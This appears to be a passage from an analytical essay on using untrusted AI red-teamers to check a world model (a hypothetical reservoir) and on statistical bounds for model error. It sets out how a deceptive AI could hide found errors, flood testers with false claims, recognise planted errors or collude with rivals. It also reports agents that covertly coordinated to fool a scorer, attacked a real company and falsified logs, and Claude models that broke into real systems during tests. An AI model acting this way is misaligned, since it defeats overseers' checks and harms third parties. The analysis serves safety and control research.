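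Suppose the engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model contains a dangerous error, and that the AI would find such an error 80 per cent of the time. Let $r$ be the probability that it reports a dangerous error once it has found one. If the AI never invents errors, then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-0.8r)}{0.1\,(1-0.8r) + 0.9}.$$

If the AI always reports what it finds, $r = 1$ and its silence lowers the chance of an error from 10 to about 2 per cent. If it hides half of what it finds, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent. If it would always hide a dangerous error, the search leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

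Nobody knows $r$ for a given AI, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for a group.

### Reports that waste tests or misdirect repairs

A confirmed error is useful whoever reports it, but confirming it takes work, and an AI can produce claims much faster than people can test them. The makers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had this problem with outsiders who used AI. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that for years more than 15 per cent of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did. Each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour and sometimes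 for up to three hours. If one report in twenty is real, that comes to at least 30 hours of work per vulnerability. The project stopped paying in January 2026.

Bench tests are scarcer than half-hours of programmers' time. If the plant can run 100 tests a year and an AI submits 2,000 claims, 20 of them true, testing claims at random would confirm about one real error a year. An AI that wanted to delay the discovery of the jam could therefore submit many plausible but false claims.

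False reports can also lead to harmful repairs. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes a later scan in which an AI service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that 3 were not bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Even a true report can do damage if the AI chooses what to leave out. Suppose the reservoir's valve settles slightly off position after each movement. The AI reports this, a bench test confirms it, and the AI suggests following every adjustment with a small correcting movement. The engineers agree. A previously safe plan with four adjustments in an hour now makes eight movements, and the valve jams on the seventh. The AI's report was correct, but it left out that the valve can jam when it moves this often.

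The AI might not need to suggest a bad repair. If the plant can make only three repairs a year, an AI that reports 20 minor errors and omits the jam can keep the engineers busy for almost seven years. The engineers should decide for themselves which repairs come first, and have a different red-teamer attack the repaired model before anyone relies on it.

### What AI has found in software

Despite these drawbacks, the case for using AI red-teamers is strong in software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Most of the evidence comes from the researchers' own company, Anthropic, which develops Claude, but the severity ratings come from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of the vulnerabilities as high-severity, equal to almost a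 fifth of all the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. According to the news site The Decoder, Mozilla also said that Claude had found whole classes of error that decades of fuzzing had missed.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a larger search with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. By late May, people, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. Of those checked, 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had claimed. Checking and repair had become the bottleneck. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

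The results for curl were more modest. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the AI tools that had already led to at least 200 bug fixes in curl, though he considers all these AI tools far better than older code analysers. He says no AI has yet reported a new *kind* of vulnerability to the project. This is compatible with Mozilla's claim, since programmers may know a kind of error well even if fuzzing doesn't catch it.

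These searches also show that a short list of finds proves little, even when nobody suspects the AI of hiding anything. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Most of them had presumably been there during the earlier search. In curl, the Mythos scan in May found only one vulnerability, but Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release was due to fix 22. Some of those may have been introduced after the May scan.

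### Why a world model is harder

Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude works best with a *task verifier*, a trusted tool it can use to check whether it has achieved its goal. If Claude thinks a web page will crash Firefox, it can open the page and see. It can then try thousands of variations and discard the ones that fail. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted the first vulnerability, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

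Nothing similar exists for the jam. Testing fifty claims about the reservoir's equipment, at an afternoon each, would occupy one test bench for ten working weeks. The AI would get no feedback in the meantime, so it would keep making the same mistakes. A detailed simulator could serve as the task verifier, but the AI would then learn to find where the model differs from the simulator, and the simulator may share the model's errors.

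The reservoir model contains no trace of what causes the valve to jam, whereas the bugs in Firefox are in the code that the AI reads. An AI can still find some omissions by reading other documents. Stenberg notes that AI tools have information about internet protocols and other people's software, so they can detect when curl's code conflicts with either. An AI might likewise compare the reservoir model with the valve's manual. If the manual limits the valve to six moves an hour, the AI could find the omission in seconds, without a simulator, but it would have to guess at a limit that nobody had written down.

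The people who receive such a guess need a way to check it. Mozilla's staff told Ben Asher and colleagues that they trusted Claude's reports because the reports included a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw and a proposed repair. For the reservoir, the test case could be the shortest schedule that should cause the jam, and the demonstration could be the design of a bench test. A proposed repair is less welcome from an untrusted AI, for the reason given above.

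### Planted errors

To find out how thoroughly an AI searches, the engineers can plant errors in a copy of the model and see how many it reports. Suppose they plant 20 and keep the list secret. The AI reports 15 of them, along with 6 genuine errors that the engineers later confirm. It has found 75 per cent of the plants. If it finds genuine errors at the same rate, those 6 are 75 per cent of the total, so there were 8 genuine errors and 2 remain. With $P$ planted errors, of which the AI reports $p$, and $g$ genuine errors reported, the estimated number of genuine errors is

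$$\hat{N} = g \times \frac{P}{p} = 6 \times \frac{20}{15} = 8.$$

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing marked fish and seeing what share of a later catch is marked.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An AI that finds only 60 per cent of errors still has about a 1 in 8 chance of finding at least 15 of the 20 planted ones. At that 60 per cent rate, its 6 genuine finds would suggest 10 genuine errors in all, with 4 remaining.

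A worse problem is that the AI may not treat planted and genuine errors alike. Throughout the table, the world model contains 8 genuine errors, and the AI has found 6 of them.

| What the AI does | Plants reported | Genuine errors reported | Estimated to remain | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything it finds | 15 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Hides a third of its finds, unable to tell which are planted | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
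| Recognises the plants and reports all 20 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hides three genuine errors | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Hides all six genuine errors | 15 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

An AI that can't tell planted errors from genuine ones gains little by hiding some of both, because the estimate is still right. If it can tell them apart, the estimate becomes misleading, because the model looks sounder the more genuine errors the AI hides. The result in the third row can also occur without dishonesty, since planted errors that are merely easier to find than genuine ones have a similar effect.

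It is difficult to plant convincing errors. A wrong constant in a textbook formula is conspicuous, and if the model is already public, the AI can find the planted errors by comparing the copy with the published version. It would be more convincing to put back errors that the engineers made and later corrected. Ben Asher and colleagues tried something similar before their main search, when they had Claude look for known vulnerabilities in old versions of Firefox. Claude found a high percentage of them, but the researchers couldn't tell how much this meant, because its training data might have described some of the vulnerabilities.

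The engineers also can't plant an error of a kind they haven't thought of. They can delete evaporation from the model because they know about it, but before the accident they could not have deleted the jam. An AI may find 75 per cent of the deleted mechanisms, which are all in textbooks, but only 30 per cent of those that nobody at the plant has considered. Its 6 genuine finds would then mean that the model had 20 such errors and that 14 remain instead of 2. I would therefore use planted errors mainly to detect a poor search. If an AI misses most of them, we have no reason to trust it when it reports nothing, but even an AI that finds them all may only be good at finding planted errors.

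### Letting the AI choose scenarios but not score them

The engineers can also limit what the AI can hide by having it only propose scenarios. A separate program that the engineers trust then runs each scenario in the world model and the detailed simulator, computes the score, and stores the result where the AI can't change it. The AI can then hide an error only by never proposing a scenario that would expose it.

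Some gaps in an AI's testing are easy to see. If it has tested 5,000 schedules and none moves the valve more than six times in an hour, although the rules allow ten, someone should ask why. Ammann's programme at ARIA requires its red team to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, which helps reveal such gaps. With more variables, gaps are normal. Twelve settings with ten values each give $10^{12}$ combinations, so a million runs cover only one in a million, and an AI can easily avoid the dangerous combinations without looking suspicious. Some of the scenarios should therefore come from a random generator that the AI can't influence.

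This arrangement doesn't help with an error that the AI noticed while reading if the simulator has the same error. For errors that get past every search, Ammann proposes checking during operation whether new observations still fit the model. At the reservoir, the gauge would reveal the jam before the flood, perhaps early enough to open another outlet, if the dam has one.

### Rewards and rivals

Paying only for confirmed errors gives an AI a reason to look for them. It worked for curl for several years, during which the bounty brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. But if a failed claim costs nothing, even a wild guess is worth submitting. Suppose a confirmed error earns $R$ points and a refuted claim loses $c$ points. A claim that has probability $p$ of being right is worth submitting only if

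$$pR > (1-p)\,c.$$

With $c = R/4$, the AI gains on average only from claims with more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. Stenberg decided against charging curl's reporters an entrance fee because international payments are a nuisance and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Neither objection applies to an AI whose reward is a number in a training program.

The penalty also discourages the AI from raising objections to a world model that are probably wrong but worth testing. If the AI thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the valve jams, it loses points on average by saying so, even though the test takes only an afternoon and the flood would be a disaster. The plant could waive the penalty for a few of these objections each month.

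The reward for reporting a flaw also has to outweigh whatever the AI gains from silence. Suppose a deceptive AI would earn 10 points for reporting the jam but values keeping it secret at 30. If no other AI is looking, it keeps quiet. If a rival AI has an 80 per cent chance of reporting the jam, secrecy is worth only $0.2 \times 30 = 6$ points on average, so the AI does better to report it first.

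Rival AIs can also be used to estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any. Suppose one AI finds 6 genuine errors and another finds 4, and 3 errors are on both lists. The first AI found 3 of the second one's 4, or 75 per cent. If it found the same share of all the errors, its 6 imply a total of 8. Together the two AIs have found 7, which leaves 1. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same errors, as different language models often do. It fails completely if they collude. For example, if both agree to report only the same 3 errors, the estimated total is 3 and the search appears complete.

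### Agents that worked together against a scorer

An incident in July 2026 suggests that keeping AIs apart is harder than it sounds. OpenAI was testing its models on tasks that asked each agent to exploit a software flaw, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR, an independent AI evaluator, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They split up the work of fooling the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

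The agents were not competing for a prize, so the incident doesn't show that rival red-teamers would collude. But the calculation with 30 points for the secret and 10 for the report assumed that each AI wants points for itself, and some of these agents put their own results at risk to help the others. Giving two AIs separate tasks and scores is evidently not enough to make them act independently. A plant that relies on competition would at least have to ensure that the rivals share no storage, software server or other channel, and it would preferably use models from different developers.

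The incident also shows a risk in rewarding red-teamers. A red-teamer that earns points when the simulator shows a flood can look for an error in the world model, or for a way to make the scoring program record a flood that never happened. The second may be easier. Before awarding points, the plant should repeat the run on a copy of the simulator that the AI has never touched. Anthropic's researchers took a similar precaution with the first bug Claude found in Firefox. One of them reproduced it on a separate virtual machine, and then two others checked it again.

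The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. An AI told to find errors in a sound world model also has an impossible task. It needs an acceptable way to finish without finding anything, but rewarding it for reporting no errors would also reward it for hiding them. The plant can avoid this by rewarding the search itself, whatever the result, for example by basing the reward on the range of scenarios that the trusted program has run.

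That program also has to keep the records, because a log that an untrusted AI can edit is no more trustworthy than the AI's own reports. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. Even accurate logs may be too long to read. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

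### Tests that reach the real world

A test can cause harm even if the AI doesn't cheat. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

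The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that its target was a real system but continued. A newer one suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. The newest stopped when it realised that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The false instructions support that view, but they explain less well why the oldest model continued.

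The distinction hardly matters to people downstream of a reservoir, because an AI that thinks it is operating a simulated valve could jam the real one in heavy rain if someone left a cable plugged in. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but a simulator that takes a second per run gets through 86,400 scenarios a day, which at that rate would include three or four such runs. The engineers should physically disconnect the valve before a simulated test and check that it no longer responds. When a test needs the real valve, a person should approve the exact sequence of commands, and a separate device should block all others.

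### One AI as planner and red-teamer

Using a separate AI to red-team the model is safer than giving the job to the AI that plans the reservoir's operation, even though the planner already knows the model and the kinds of plan it is likely to propose. A deceptive AI in both roles could find the jam, report that the model is sound, and then submit a plan with eight movements in the rain, which the verifier would accept. If a separate red-teamer hides the jam, a flood follows only if the planner happens to use the same error or the two AIs have coordinated.

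Having the same AI plan and red-team is a problem even if the AI is honest. If it believes that the valve always works, it will rely on that belief when planning and see no reason to question it when searching for flaws. A second copy would probably believe the same thing. The plant could extend ARIA's separation of builders and attackers to AI models, so that no model red-teams plans made by its own copies.

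The planner's plans are useful to a red-teamer even if nobody trusts its reports. An AI that wants to exploit the jam must eventually propose a schedule with more than six movements in an hour. The engineers can collect the planner's certified plans and first test anything in them that the operators have never done. They don't need to know whether the planner chose eight movements out of malice, by accident, or because frequent adjustments follow customers' orders more closely.

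### How far to rely on them

The best argument for untrusted AI red-teamers is that a plant can use the errors they report without trusting the AIs themselves. They can search more of a model than people have time for, and the results in Firefox suggest that they will find errors that experts and older tools have missed. Somebody who wants to cause a flood may have access to a similar AI, so not looking for the errors is also risky. If the AI hides everything it finds, the chance of a dangerous error stays at 10 per cent, the same as before the search.

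The last step is the weak point. Perhaps nobody knew about the jam before the search, but afterwards an untrusted AI knows about it and the engineers don't. That makes the engineers worse off if the AI, or anything it can communicate with, has a say in the plans, or if a clean report persuades them to hold the water higher or cancel a bench test. An opponent of AI red-teaming could add that such persuasion is hard to resist, especially after the AI has reported 50 real errors and the engineers have come to like it.

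The evidence from software doesn't settle the matter, because it mostly concerns findings that people could check quickly. For a world model, the argument for using these red-teamers seems to me stronger only where the plant can isolate the red-teamer from the planner and has enough capacity to test its claims. Even then, a report of no errors shouldn't be enough to loosen a safety rule. The reservoir's limit of two valve movements an hour should stay in force until somebody has moved a valve three times in an hour and observed the result.

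## What an unsuccessful search says about the remaining error

Suppose honest, capable red-teamers have searched the reservoir model for a year and found no false-safe errors. The plant's operators want to derive from this result a *model-error bound*, an upper limit on how often, or by how much, the model is wrong under stated conditions. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can justify such a bound.

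Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proofs partly because testing can't give strong guarantees. Red-teamers may miss serious failures. They examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Confidence in a world model also depends partly on testing, however. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and they consider only level 8 and above strong. Automated red-teaming is at level 4, or level 5 if it also uses the system's internal states. Level 8 requires a formula for how much a search of limited length has left uncovered. The scale is meant for checking the AI against the model. If a plant also used it to grade checks of the model against the world, and relied on red-teaming for those checks, even a level 10 proof about the AI would depend on level 4 evidence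 about the model.

They reply, as before, that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, similarly describes the aim as a kind of engineering with explicit assumptions and tolerances. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This precedent supports testing as well as theory, because the evidence for the theory is the number of real bridges that stayed up.

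Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers work out directly what could go wrong. He also points out that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He criticises a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans, because biologists can't yet explain much of the RNA in the human body. Other critics argue more generally that nobody can quantify a mechanism they have never thought of.

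Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without specifying the temperature. She suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. Overapproximations like this tend to rule out useful things too, and this one would rule out some gene therapies. She recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids, but not for chatbots. A commenter on her essay, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations of this kind are feasible.

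Ammann's check would cover viruses that nobody has seen, provided they enter cells the way she describes. It wouldn't cover a sequence that does harm some other way, and it doesn't indicate how likely that is. So the critics are right about calculations made inside a model, but only partly right about tests in the real world, because people can count the effects of a mechanism without understanding it. If the plant's staff run certified plans and count the floods, their count includes any flood caused by a jammed valve, even if nobody knows that valves can jam.

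### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Let $p$ be the probability that a certified plan violates the specification on a given day. If the days are independent, $n$ days pass without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Once this has happened, the engineers can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of $p$ that would have given it less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

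$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the plant needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the plant needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude from a self-driving car's million safe miles that its failure rate is probably below one failure per million miles. A million safe miles supports that claim with 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit would be three failures per million miles.

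At one trial a day, 30,000 trials take 82 years. Counting hours instead doesn't help, because 1 in 10,000 days is 1 in 240,000 hours, and ruling out a higher rate takes 720,000 hours, or 82 years again. Ten identical plants could collect the evidence in a little over eight years, but the limit would still allow a flood every 27 years on average.

The trials must also resemble what the AI will do, so they have to use plans that the deployed planner proposes and the verifier accepts, with each kind of weather occurring as often as it naturally does. Eighty years of the operators' schedules, which contain no busy hours, would not count. A set of 30,000 random candidates from the planner would not count either, because the planner doesn't choose among its candidates at random.

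Testing one valve 30,000 times gives good evidence about that valve but only one independent observation of valves of its type. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 valve in 20 has a factory defect, an engineer has to test 59 different valves and find no defects.

### Tests chosen to cause failures

A red-teamer chooses unusual scenarios, so the 3/n formula doesn't apply. Suppose a red-teamer tries 30,000 scenarios that look dangerous and none causes a flood. The failure rate in normal operation may be far below the formula's 1 in 10,000 if the red-teamer chose well, or far above it if the real danger lies in plans that look harmless, and we can't tell which from the number of tests.

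A successful attack proves that a false-safe error exists, but an unsuccessful search only makes one less likely. In the earlier example, an honest search lowered the chance from 10 to about 2 per cent. These figures are the chance that an error exists, not how often the AI's plans will run into it.

Targeted tests can still contribute to a limit on the failure rate if someone knows how often the targeted situation arises. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the planner's certified plans has an hour with more than six valve movements. Random sampling would include such a plan only about once in 1,000 days. The red team instead draws 30 of these busy plans at random and runs them with the water low, counting any jam as a failure. If none jams, the 3/n formula gives a limit of 1 in 10 for the busy plans. Their contribution to the overall failure rate is then at most

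$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

For this suspected fault, 30 targeted tests are as useful as 30,000 random ones. But the targeted tests provide no evidence about the other 999 plans in every 1,000, or about anything the red team doesn't suspect.

### Conformal bounds on the size of the error

The engineers may prefer a limit on the size of the model's error, which would tell them how much margin to leave. *Conformal prediction* provides one without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. Let $e_i$ be the real peak level on day $i$ minus the predicted peak, and suppose the engineers have measured it on $n$ days. The method assumes that these days and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ errors is equally likely. The next error is then no more likely than any other to be the largest, so

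$$\Pr\big[e_{n+1} > \max(e_1,\dots,e_n)\big] \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A level of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration runs. With fewer, the method gives no finite limit at that level. With 99,999 runs, the engineers could use the tenth-largest error as the limit, so a few extreme days would not determine it.

This takes a third as many runs as the 3/n formula because the guarantee is weaker. The 1 in 10,000 is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the plant might have collected. In about 37 per cent of those sets, the true chance of exceeding the limit is higher than 1 in 10,000, and in about 5 per cent it is higher than 3 in 10,000.

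*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses a similar argument to decide when a simulator's output should trigger a warning. The method takes pairs of simulated and true outcomes, keeps those in which the true outcome was unsafe, and scores how safe each one looked in the simulation. It then warns about a new case unless that case looks safer than nearly all of these. This limits the share of unsafe cases that get no warning. By the ranking argument above, a limit of 1 in 100 needs at least 99 real unsafe outcomes, so the method is better suited to common, minor failures such as small robot collisions than to rare disasters such as floods.

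*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) estimates a probabilistic limit on the gap between simulation and hardware, then adds disturbances of that size to the simulator before testing a controller. A four-legged robot's real movements stayed within the range the adjusted simulator predicted. But the test scenarios were randomised, so the result is little evidence about a planner that seeks out the simulator's errors.

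Exchangeability fails if the valve wears out, if the calibration runs all come from one dry summer, or if a new planner produces different plans. Ideally, a system would detect when conditions no longer match those of its calibration. Oefinger and colleagues list conformal prediction among the possible tools for this, but say that no reliable detection method yet works across different kinds of robots.

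Simulating the 27 years of daily calibration runs would take less than three hours at a second each, but the simulator must also be checked against reality. Suppose the world model and the valve maker's simulator differ by at most 3 units, except in 1 case in 10,000. The plant then compares the simulator with reality on 99 days and finds a largest difference of 2 units, which supports a 2-unit limit at the 1 in 100 level. Adding the two limits puts the world model within 5 units of reality, but the chance that this fails may be as high as 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in 100, or about 1 in 99. More simulated runs would hardly reduce that chance, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of real ones.

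### Estimating what a fuzzer has yet to find

Software testers face a similar problem when a fuzzer has run for weeks without finding a bug. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme et al., 2021) recommends estimating the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input makes the program do something new, such as run a line of code that no earlier input reached. If every undiscovered bug involves some new behaviour, the chance that the next input reveals a bug can't be higher than the discovery probability.

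A classic estimate of the discovery probability, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

$$\frac{\text{number of behaviours seen exactly once}}{\text{number of runs}}.$$

If 5 kinds of behaviour have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 simulated days, the chance that the next day shows something new is about 5 in 10,000. A large number of kinds seen only once suggests that many more remain unseen.

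The estimate assumes that inputs are chosen the same way throughout the search. A *greybox* fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and varies them, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises as it runs. Böhme and colleagues found that the usual estimators then substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop a search that needs to run orders of magnitude longer, so the team developed estimators that account for this effect. The error-seeking policies of Dann and colleagues also change as they learn, so red-teaming a world model with them would raise the same problem.

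Even a correct estimate applies only to the fuzzer's next input. To make the same estimate for the next day at the reservoir, the engineers would have to draw the runs from the deployed planner's certified plans. They would also have to record the relevant variables. If they classify simulated days only by water level, they can't distinguish the seventh valve movement from the sixth until the valve jams.

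### Coverage arguments that assume smoothness

A different approach is to test the model at closely spaced points and argue that its error can't change much between them. Suppose every state lies within a distance $r$ of a tested one, the largest error at any tested point is $g$, and the error changes by at most $L$ when the state changes by one unit. The error is then at most

$$g + L\,r$$

everywhere, including for plans that an adversary chooses. Unlike the statistical methods above, this one doesn't require the test cases to resemble the deployed planner's choices.

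The assumption that the error is smooth seems reasonable for the water level. If the engineers test every 2 units, no level is more than 1 unit from a tested one. If the error also changes by at most 0.1 units for each unit of level, the error between test points can exceed the largest measured error by at most 0.1 units. The assumption fails for the number of valve movements, as it did for Bayesian optimisation. An engineer who tested up to six movements and assumed the error was smooth would wrongly conclude that seven were safe, so this variable needs the eleven separate tests described earlier.

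*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for systems with random disturbances. For each state and action, the bound limits how far one system's average next state can be from the other's prediction. It covers the whole state space, but holds only with a stated confidence because the engineers estimate averages from samples. The chances of being wrong add up over the state variables, so if each of ten variables has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding its limit, the guarantee for all ten holds with at least 90 per cent confidence.

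The number of tests is the main practical obstacle. Testing ten values per variable takes 100 tests for two variables and a million for six. The value of $L$ is a more fundamental problem, because measuring it everywhere would require testing everywhere. Physical knowledge may justify a value of $L$ for a mechanism that engineers understand, but an undiscovered mechanism may be as abrupt as the jam.

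### Starting from a partial opinion

None of these methods can take a careful audit or a good red-teaming campaign into account. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed from 2011 for safety-critical software, can. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody at the plant could justify. The conservative version requires less, for instance only the probability $\theta$ that the certified plans never fail. It then fills in whatever the engineers left unstated with the probabilities that give the most pessimistic result.

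Suppose the plant wants to know whether the failure rate is at most $p^*$. The worst case is that, if the plans can fail, their failure rate is only just above $p^*$, because trials without a failure are then least informative. After $n$ such trials,

$$\Pr[\,p \le p^* \mid \text{no failures}\,] \ge \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}.$$

The table shows how many failure-free trials the plant would need to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

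| Starting probability that certified plans never fail | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,400 |
| 50% | about 29,400 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | none |

Replacing "never fail" with "fail less than once in a million days" hardly changes the numbers. If the engineers can't assign a positive probability to any claim of this kind, no number of trials is enough.

This method properly accounts for unsuccessful attacks, because a thorough search by people with varied experience is a reason to raise $\theta$. But someone still has to choose $\theta$, and the critics' objection about unknown mechanisms applies to that choice. In the last row, the guarantee depends entirely on opinion. The plant's engineers might well have chosen 95 per cent before the accident, since nobody there had seen a valve stick. A cautious regulator could calculate the result for several values of $\theta$ and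 accept the plan only if it passes at a value that sceptical outsiders would also accept.

The 95 per cent here is a degree of belief about this plant's failure rate, whereas the 3/n formula limits how often the method would mislead its users.

### Failure rates too low to test

The limit for a catastrophe must be much lower than 1 in 10,000 days. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that floods occur at most once in 1,000 years on average would take 3,000 years without a flood at the plant.

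Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, examined this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n formula, showing that software meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would still take about 34 years.

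Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the components fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in $n$ uses, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in $n^2$ uses. Suppose the dam has two outlets that each fail at most once in 1,000 days. About 3,000 trials of each can establish this, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of at most one in a million. Without assuming independence, we would have to test the joint rate directly, which would take three million trials. Butler and Finelli object to assuming independence for software written in several versions, and Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that the objection is realistic.

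Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. They showed that if an observer starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a time $t$ without failing, the chance that it will survive for another $t$ is only about one half. More generally, the chance that it survives for a further time $s$ is

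$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After ten years without a flood, such an observer would therefore put the probability of a flood at about 50 per cent over the next ten years and about 9 per cent over the next year. A much more optimistic forecast has to rest mainly on the observer's prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good development practice, redundancy and combining different kinds of evidence. These help, but not enough to justify the extremely low failure rates that some systems require.

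These results are about frequencies, so they don't rule out stronger conclusions from physics. An engineer can be confident that water won't flow uphill without watching it for three billion hours. But a certificate for a whole reservoir also relies on much less certain claims about valves, gauges and farmers, and its failure rate can't be lower than the failure rate of any of those claims.

### Evidence after a repair

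Suppose the valve jams in trial 20,000. The engineers add the jam to the world model, and the verifier now rejects the failed plan. They still can't delete the failure and count the other 19,999 trials as a clean record, because the repair may be wrong and the model may have other faults of the same kind. If three different errors have each appeared once in 30,000 trials, Good and Turing's estimate is that errors nobody has seen yet will cause failures in about 3 of every 30,000 further trials. Even if the engineers repair all three errors perfectly, the estimated failure rate is still about 1 in 10,000.

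Restarting the count is safest, but the plant can sometimes justify keeping part of the old evidence. Suppose 30,000 trials have passed without a flood, and the plant then adds the limit of two valve movements an hour as a precaution. The verifier now rejects half of the plans it used to accept. If the planner still chooses among the remaining plans in the same proportions, about 15,000 of the old trials count, and the upper bound on the chance of a flood per trial rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, even if the precaution has made the system safer.

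In practice, the proportions probably won't stay the same. A planner that can no longer make eight movements may move the valve twice in every hour, which it rarely did before. If no plan becomes more than $\kappa$ times as common as it was in the trials, the new failure rate is at most $\kappa$ times the old one. Here $\kappa$ is the coverage constant from Dann and colleagues' bound, applied to whole plans. If the repair lets the verifier accept plans it used to reject, the old trials contain none of them, so no finite $\kappa$ exists.

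Updating the planner can be just as disruptive, even if the world model and the verifier stay the same. Suppose 1 candidate plan in a million exploits an error and looks better than all the others. The original planner compares 10 candidates a day, so it chooses a flawed plan about once in 100,000 days and has a 74 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the plant then installs a faster planner that compares 10,000 candidates a day, the chance of choosing a flawed plan rises to about 1 in 100 each day, a hundred times the limit that the old trials supported.

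The evidence also goes out of date even if nobody changes the plant's design. If the trials take 82 years, operators will have replaced the valve several times before the trials finish.

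## Carrying an error bound into the safety certificate

Suppose the engineers have good evidence that the reservoir model is wrong in at most 1 hour in 10,000. The verifier's proof doesn't cover those hours, so the engineers have to combine the proof with the error rate to learn anything about the real reservoir. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest way to do this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for $n$ steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

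$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

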